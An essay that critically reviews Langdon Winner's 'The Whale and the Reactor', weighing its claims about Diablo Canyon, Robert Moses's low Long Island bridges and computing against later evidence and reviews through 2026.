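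Winner gives the example of Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State. A geneticist, Dante Picciano, reported that the chemicals might have caused much of an apparent increase in chromosome damage among residents, but added that people should interpret the results with prudence because the study lacked a proper control group (p. 144). Winner complains that scientists have to be scrupulous when they study the consequences of dumping that may itself have been reckless.

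Winner does not want to ban the word "risk", which he thinks was right for early research on recombinant DNA, where the uncertainty was real (p. 152). But he says the debate about the safety of nuclear power pushed out almost everything else worth discussing about it (p. 153).

His advice is sound where the harm is obvious and nobody needs the thing that causes it, as with the pit. But people need electricity, so if a power station closes, they will get it from another source, which will also do some harm. Anyone choosing between the two has to compare them, and calling both hazards does not make the comparison easier.

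Chapter 9 is about "values". The word used to mean the worth of a thing, but people now mostly use it for something inside a person's head (p. 157). If values are only feelings, there is no point in asking for reasons, and people lose any "rational basis for common action" (p. 159). Winner would rather people said "consumer preferences" when they mean that, and stated and defended their moral principles when they mean those (p. 162). He adds that no one is an expert in these matters, so the discussion has to include everyone (p. 163).

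### Can other people share the verdict?

Winner's verdict on Diablo Canyon is weak by the standard of chapter 9. He says the plant is "out of place, out of proportion, out of reason", and that if people ever become unable to see this, society will have "lost its bearings" (p. 176). This treats disagreement as a sign that something is wrong with the person who disagrees. An engineer who stood on the same hill and thought the domes were beautiful would not learn from the essay why she was mistaken. Winner says he learned "infinitely more" from seeing the reactor than from all the studies he had read (p. 175), but he is describing his own experience, and she could describe a different one.

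Winner could have made a better argument from the same material. Wild coast like this is scarce and nobody can make more of it, whereas a company can build a power station in many places, so building one there should require an especially good reason. A person who had never seen the whale could accept that. But this argument about where to put a reactor involves comparing sites and their costs, and Winner says that sort of weighing cannot change his mind. It also has to allow for the fact, which he mentions himself, that when he was a boy hardly anyone could visit Diablo Canyon without knowing a rancher who owned land there, and that he first saw it from PG&E's bus (p. 164).

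Winner also makes oddly little use of the test from chapter 3 in his verdict. He says the plant is a tribute to people who put power and profit first, but he doesn't work out who gained or lost power because of it. Only his objection about policing deals with the kind of society that a reactor brings with it.

### The plant from 1986 to 2026

The two reactors entered commercial service in 1985 and 1986, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Diablo Canyon receives partial Civil Nuclear Credit payment*. In 2016 PG&E agreed with environmental groups and labour unions to close them when their licences ran out in 2024 and 2025.

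The state changed its position in September 2022, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 846, a law that allowed the plant to stay open until 2030. A 2026 statement from his office, *Governor Newsom welcomes approval of Diablo Canyon license renewals*, attributes the extension to the need for a reliable grid in extreme weather. The law authorized a state loan, and the federal government awarded up to $1.1 billion.

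On April 2, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed both of Diablo Canyon's licences for twenty years, to November 2, 2044, and August 26, 2045 (*NRC Issues 100th Renewed License with Diablo Canyon Approvals*, 2026). As of December 2026, state law still required the plant to close by the end of 2030 unless the legislature acted. In August, Newsom had said that he would not push for a further extension that year and would leave the matter to the next governor (Hanna, *Newsom says he won't push for a Diablo Canyon extension this year*, 2026).

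Some of Winner's standard objections have held up better than others. He was right about the waste. Penn reports that the federal government still has no permanent place for spent fuel, so power plants still store it themselves. The accident he feared has not happened. Hayes, the regulator's senior resident inspector at the plant, reports in the slides *Current Status* that every performance indicator for 2025 was in the green band, the best one. That is reassuring about how PG&E runs the plant, but forty years of operation at one site is weak evidence about the chance of a very rare disaster. Opponents were still raising concerns about safety and cost in August 2026, as Yamamura (2026) reports in *Environmental Orgs Sound Alarm on Extending Diablo Canyon's Operations into 2045*.

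### Did nuclear power bring the policing he feared?

Winner was right about security inside nuclear plants, where federal rules require armed guards and background checks on workers. But Ayres's forecast has not really been tested, because the United States never made widespread use of plutonium as a fuel. Nothing in the history of Diablo Canyon shows the wiretaps and informers spreading to the general public. Police did make mass arrests there, but they also arrest people who blockade army bases and logging roads, so such arrests are not specific to nuclear power.

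Decisions about the plant have also stayed more open than Winner's account would suggest, and its authoritarian workplace has so far existed alongside fairly ordinary democratic politics. PG&E negotiated the plant's closure with some of its critics, and elected legislators then reversed the plan. The American Nuclear Society's *Extending Operations of Diablo Canyon Power Plant* (2026), a letter urging legislators to keep the plant open until 2045, mentions an independent state committee that has inspected it and reported publicly for more than three decades.

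Another of Winner's predictions fits the later history better. He wrote that the need to keep large systems running tends to push aside other moral and political reasons (p. 36). The state gave up the closure plan because it needed the electricity. By 2026 the American Nuclear Society was telling legislators that they had to decide that year, since PG&E needed about two years to obtain fuel. These may be good reasons, but they leave little time to discuss what kind of society Californians want.

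### The climate

Winner did not weigh the plant's effect on the climate. Loeb notes that even his chapter on nature has no real mention of climate change, which makes it feel dated. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom says that in 2024 Diablo Canyon supplied about 10 percent of California's electricity and 16 percent of its zero-carbon electricity. The American Nuclear Society puts its output at 18,000 gigawatt-hours a year. A gas-fired plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so generating the same electricity from gas would emit about 7 million tonnes a year.

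The real saving is probably smaller, because solar and wind power would replace some of the output. Yamamura reports that opponents go further and say the plant causes wind and solar energy to go to waste. But as long as California burns gas when the sun is down, closing the plant is likely to increase emissions for at least some years.

This is a better argument for keeping the plant open than for having built it. Closing the reactors in 2030 would not soon restore the cove Winner wanted to save, and someone could consistently think that PG&E should have built elsewhere and that the state should now keep the plant running. His claim that no calculation could have made a difference is much harder to defend. Carbon dioxide warms and acidifies the sea the whale lives in, so a person who shares his feeling for that coast has a reason to want the emissions counted.

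## How the book was received and how its claims have fared

Alvin Weinberg praised the book in *A Wake-Up Call for Technological Somnambulists*, his review for *The Scientist*, calling the essays "graceful" and Winner "an artful social critic". He had more reason than most reviewers to dislike it, since it called a nuclear plant a hideous mistake. Weinberg was a physicist who had long directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a reviewer in *Physics Today* had once described him as an "unashamed enthusiast" for nuclear energy. In 1965 he had coined the term "technological fix" for the use of engineering to get around social and political problems, as Johnston (2018) recounts in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*. Winner thought engineering was more likely to create such problems. Weinberg singled out the essays on appropriate technology, decentralization and computers,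 where Winner asks questions so basic that other people are embarrassed to ask them. None of the three is mainly about nuclear power, so Weinberg could admire them without changing his mind about reactors.

*Kirkus Reviews* thought Winner succeeded very well in waking readers up to the word games that policy makers play, but complained that, like other philosophers, he "does better at pointing the finger than proffering a plan". That criticism is fair, given how vague Winner is about the institutions he wants. The *New York Times Book Review* was more forgiving, saying that identifying the right questions was perhaps the most a new philosophy of technology could expect to achieve. *Isis*, a journal of the history of science, called the book "the philosopher's equivalent of superb public history". The University of Chicago Press quotes these last two reviews on its page for the second edition,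 and publishers naturally choose favorable passages.

Weinberg and the Kirkus reviewer both repeated as fact Winner's example of some low bridges on Long Island. The example became the best-known and most disputed part of the book.

### Robert Moses and the low bridges

Robert Moses, a public official, built many of New York's roads, bridges and parks between the 1920s and the 1970s. According to Winner, some two hundred overpasses on Long Island are unusually low, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the curb, because Moses wanted to keep buses, which were twelve feet tall, off his parkways (pp. 22-23). White people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, his celebrated public park, but poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, could not take the parkways. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

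The example matters to Winner because the politics come before the bridges are used (p. 25). People used them to get cars from one place to another, and anyone who looked only at that use would have noticed nothing wrong. If the story is true, it is a very direct counterexample to the tool view.

Winner took the story of Moses's low bridges from *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Moses. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces it to two of Caro's interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, described buying a yardstick, measuring one of the bridges at eleven feet at the curb, and realizing what "the old son of a gun" had done. Koppelman inferred the motive from the height, so Shapiro is the only witness to an order. The *Washington Post*'s fact check,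 *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges* (2021), reports that Shapiro gave Caro 100 hours of interviews on condition that Caro use nothing until after Shapiro's death. Shapiro died in 1972, before the book came out, so no later historian could question him about it.

Joerges, a German sociologist, argues that the bridges did not cut anyone off from the beaches. A railway had served Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. He also cites a 1951 report in which Moses blamed an 80-cent fare for sending low-income families to Coney Island instead. More importantly, American parkways generally banned buses and trucks. The one exception Joerges found was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where bus companies won access after a long debate. Engineers told him that with commercial traffic already banned, there was no reason to pay for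 higher bridges. Joerges calls Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel" but concludes that he was doing what other parks commissioners did.

The ban on buses is a good argument, but it doesn't settle the question, because a later official could lift a ban quickly, whereas replacing two hundred bridges would take years and a lot of money. Someone who wanted to keep buses out for good had a reason to want both the ban and the bridges.

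Woolgar and Cooper (1999) replied to Joerges in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, published in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science*. They printed a timetable of buses to Jones Beach at the back of their paper. Berry (2015) recalled on a mailing list for historians of computing that they had thought of publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". The timetable is weaker evidence than it looks, because Caro had already accepted that buses reached the beach. He wrote that they had to use local roads, which made the trip long and tiring. Winner, too, wrote of limiting access to the beach, not ending it.

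The timetable is stronger evidence against other people's retellings than against Winner's own version. Joerges found a sociology article that described Moses as an architect and the parkways as the only way to the beaches, and credited Winner with discovering how low the bridges were.

Woolgar and Cooper called the story an urban legend that nobody could ever settle, and said that artefacts in general are too ambivalent to have one definite politics. They did not want to declare Winner refuted. Joerges answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999) that urban legends have no known author, whereas this story did. He expected people to cite the story less in future. But in November 2021 Pete Buttigieg, the US transportation secretary, alluded to it at the White House, which prompted the *Post*'s fact check.

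### Measuring the bridges

By then there was better evidence. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, had long doubted the story. In the opening of his 2017 article, which is on the history site Bunk as *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, he points out that Moses also gave Harlem a splendid swimming pool. So he measured the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway, the road to Jones Beach, and 20 on three other parkways of about the same age. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, reproduces his averages:

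| Parkway | Bridges measured | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Southern State (Moses), eastbound | 20 | 2.73 m (108 in) |
| Bronx River | 7 | 2.94 m (116 in) |
| Hutchinson River | 7 | 3.08 m (121 in) |
| Saw Mill River | 6 | 3.13 m (123 in) |

Four of the bridges on the Southern State Parkway are less than eight feet high, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had apparently been right. Campanella's figures are evidence against the idea that Moses was following normal practice.

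The bridge heights are weaker evidence of Moses's motive. Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University, told the *Post* that buses today are about 118 inches tall and need some clearance, so even the Saw Mill would not be safe for them. He did not know how tall buses were in the 1920s, but Winner's own figure of twelve feet, or 144 inches, strengthens the objection, because a bus that tall could not have passed under the average bridge on any of the four roads. If ordinary parkway bridges already stopped buses, Moses gained little by building lower ones. Cost may also explain the low bridges. Kenneth Jackson, a historian at Columbia, told the *Post* that the landscape architect in charge of the design had given that as the reason. The *Post* concluded that the matter "cannot be easily resolved".

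Caro had other evidence of discrimination at Jones Beach, much of it unrelated to the bridges. He wrote that Black groups found it very hard to get permits for chartered buses, and that the few Black lifeguards worked on the most distant beaches. In 1967 he and his wife stood at the entrance to the parking lot, counted visitors by race, and found very few Black people. The bridges cannot explain why so few Black visitors came by car, because cars could pass under them.

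Moses probably wanted to keep buses away from Jones Beach, and his bridges were unusually low. The claim that he built them low for that reason still depends on Shapiro's testimony.

### What is left without the bridges

James Sumner (2015), who teaches the essay, pointed out in the same mailing-list discussion that only three of its paragraphs are about Moses. He thought Winner's argument about nuclear power was stronger, although Diablo Canyon did not lead to the policing of the public that Winner feared. Sumner also suspected that most people who learn the idea from the bridges later notice enough other examples to stay convinced even if someone disproved the bridge story.

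Joerges thinks Moses's bridges were Winner's only plausible example of a designer deliberately building a social relation into a physical thing. McCormick's moulding machines are not quite the same, because McCormick bought them rather than designed them, and another owner might have installed them without breaking a union. Without the Moses story, Winner would therefore lack a good example of such deliberate design.

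The best replacement for the Moses example is two pages later in the same chapter. During the 1970s, disabled Americans pointed out that ordinary buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing fixtures kept many of them out of public life (p. 25). Winner thinks this came from long neglect more than from anyone's intention. Anyone can check that a flight of steps stops a wheelchair without knowing what the architect intended. The example also fits the idea of sleepwalking much better, since Moses, if Caro is right, acted deliberately.

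Winner now seems less attached to the details of the story about Moses's bridges. In his 2020 preface, he puts them over the Long Island Expressway, a different road, and says that, "whatever one thinks" of them, they can inspire people to look for other political artifacts. He had told Joerges in 1994 that he was interested in moral issues and political choices, not theories, but a moral complaint against Moses also depends on what Moses did.

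### The quarrel with the constructivists

Woolgar and Winner had been arguing for years before the timetable appeared. Woolgar was a prominent social constructivist. Constructivists explain a technology by studying the groups that argued over its design, and many of them also treat what it does as open to interpretation. In 1986 Winner saw "an obvious wisdom" in looking for the social forces behind a device (pp. 20-21). He objected only to the conclusion that the device itself did not matter.

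Winner became less patient with constructivism as it grew more popular. In 1991 he attacked it in an address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology in Puerto Rico, which Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, remembered as "somewhat provocative". In 1993 he published "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". A black box is a device that people use without knowing what goes on inside, and constructivists were proud of opening such boxes. Winner's main complaint, quoted in STS Infrastructures' notes on the paper, is that they showed an "almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". They could explain why one design beat another, but seldom asked how the winning design then affected communities or people's sense of themselves. For example, a historian who worked in this way could explain how the moulding machines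 got into McCormick's factory without covering the union's later disappearance.

Woolgar had made the opposite complaint in 1991. As Joerges reports it, Woolgar objected that Winner treats the effects of a technology as settled when people disagree about them. The later history of the bridges partly supports both Woolgar and Winner. Winner did rely on one book when he stated an effect, and it turned out to be disputable. Woolgar and Cooper had expected the dispute to go on without progress, but Campanella measured the bridges, and the claim that they were nothing unusual became much harder to defend.

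Other philosophers were more willing to borrow from the constructivists. Brey gives Andrew Feenberg as an example in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*. Some readers have since forgotten the quarrel. In 2015, Thomas Haigh complained on the mailing list that people increasingly cite "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" as shorthand for social construction, and he recommended the 1993 paper to them.

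### Mythinformation

Winner predicted the consequences of computers better than the criticism of his bridge example might suggest. In chapter 6 he uses "mythinformation" to mean the "almost religious conviction" that computers and easy access to electronic information will automatically produce a better world (p. 105). According to Loeb, a sensible person would choose a political goal and then look for technology that served it, but computer enthusiasts started with the computer and redescribed political problems as shortages of information, because computers are good at supplying information.

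Winner doubted that democracy's problem was a lack of information. He thought democracy depended on people's willingness to act together for common ends, and that following events on a screen could make them feel involved while reducing their desire to act (p. 111).

Winner forecast that the computer revolution would have a "distinctively conservative character" and would mostly give more power to those who already had a great deal (p. 107). He also feared that people who knew they were being watched through data banks might give up political activity as too risky (p. 115). He thought that people who met face to face less often might become easier for employers, advertisers and political leaders to influence (p. 116).

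Loeb thought it was fairly clear by 2020 that Winner had been right about the effect of computers. That seems correct about the concentration of power, but Winner had predicted gains for people who were already powerful, and some of the people who gained most were newcomers, such as Mark Zuckerberg, who, as Loeb mentions, was about two years old when the book came out. Computing did upset the old order among companies, as the enthusiasts had hoped, but power then became concentrated again among the newcomers. Winner's fear that surveillance would frighten people into passivity has held up less well. Loeb himself describes public resistance to facial recognition as a hopeful sign.

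Winner also underestimated how large computing would become. A blogger for *The New Atlantis*, writing about twenty-five years after the book, noted that Winner lists electronic communications as only one of several great systems, alongside agribusiness, medicine and warfare. The blogger found his general description of society still accurate, but thought that computer networks had since become the central technology, shaping how people think about all the others.

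### The second edition

The 2020 edition adds a preface, a chapter on the internet, and a postscript. The postscript was soon out of date, because Winner describes the planned closure of Diablo Canyon, which California postponed two years later.

In the preface Winner recalls that many social scientists first dismissed his question about artifacts as a blunder. Now, he says, his "once bizarre heresy" sometimes seems "a weary truism". He adds an ancient example, the long walls that connected Athens to its port. The Spartans demanded that the Athenians take them down because they would give Athens an advantage in any war. This avoids the problem with the Moses example, since the Spartans said openly what they thought the walls would do. The rest of the preface is rather gloomy. Winner writes that proposals for public institutions to deal with the harm from new technologies have been "consistently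 rebuffed", and that innovation and oligarchy now look like "fraternal twins".

The new chapter, "Beyond Techno-narcissism", extends the argument about mythinformation to social media. Winner calls the internet a "pseudopublic realm" that reminds people of active democracy but lacks the conditions for it, and that encourages "toxic discourse" and authoritarian rule (p. 192 of the second edition). He says people "yield unthinkingly" to manipulation and misinformation online (p. 187). This charge resembles sleepwalking but differs somewhat, because in 1986 Winner mostly blamed people for not asking what they were building, whereas here other people are deliberately misleading them.

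Loeb thinks the book fully deserved a new edition, though he finds it uneven. He thinks the first three chapters have aged best. The chapter on appropriate technology, which Winner wrote as a post-mortem on a recent failure, now reads like a historical curiosity. Winner's complaint that philosophers neglect technology is also out of date, partly because so many have since responded to it.

Loeb also has doubts about Winner's idea of democracy. He finds Winner's praise of New England town meetings and face-to-face talk "rather romantic", and asks whether everyone at such a meeting really takes part equally, and what sorts of people it favours. He imagines Winner replying that people should create technologies to solve those problems, which leaves open whether the internet could be one. Winner's own example of disabled access complicates his preference for meeting in person, because a hall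 at the top of a flight of steps shuts some citizens out, and a video call might let them take part.

### Artificial intelligence

Winner said little about artificial intelligence in 1986. He wrote that premature claims about it rested on "narrow but impressive demonstrations of computer performance", and he remarked that children have always imagined their dolls were alive (p. 14). AI systems are no longer so narrow. His point about people's expectations of computers may still be useful, because people can expect too much of even a capable machine.

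In the 2020 preface, Winner lists artificial intelligence among the fields where people now discuss political artifacts. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), for example, opens by stating that all technological work has "some political dimension", and supports this with Winner and the Moses bridges. Winner was more cautious and made an exception for trivial innovations. The paper cites Woolgar and Cooper alongside him for the story of the bridges.
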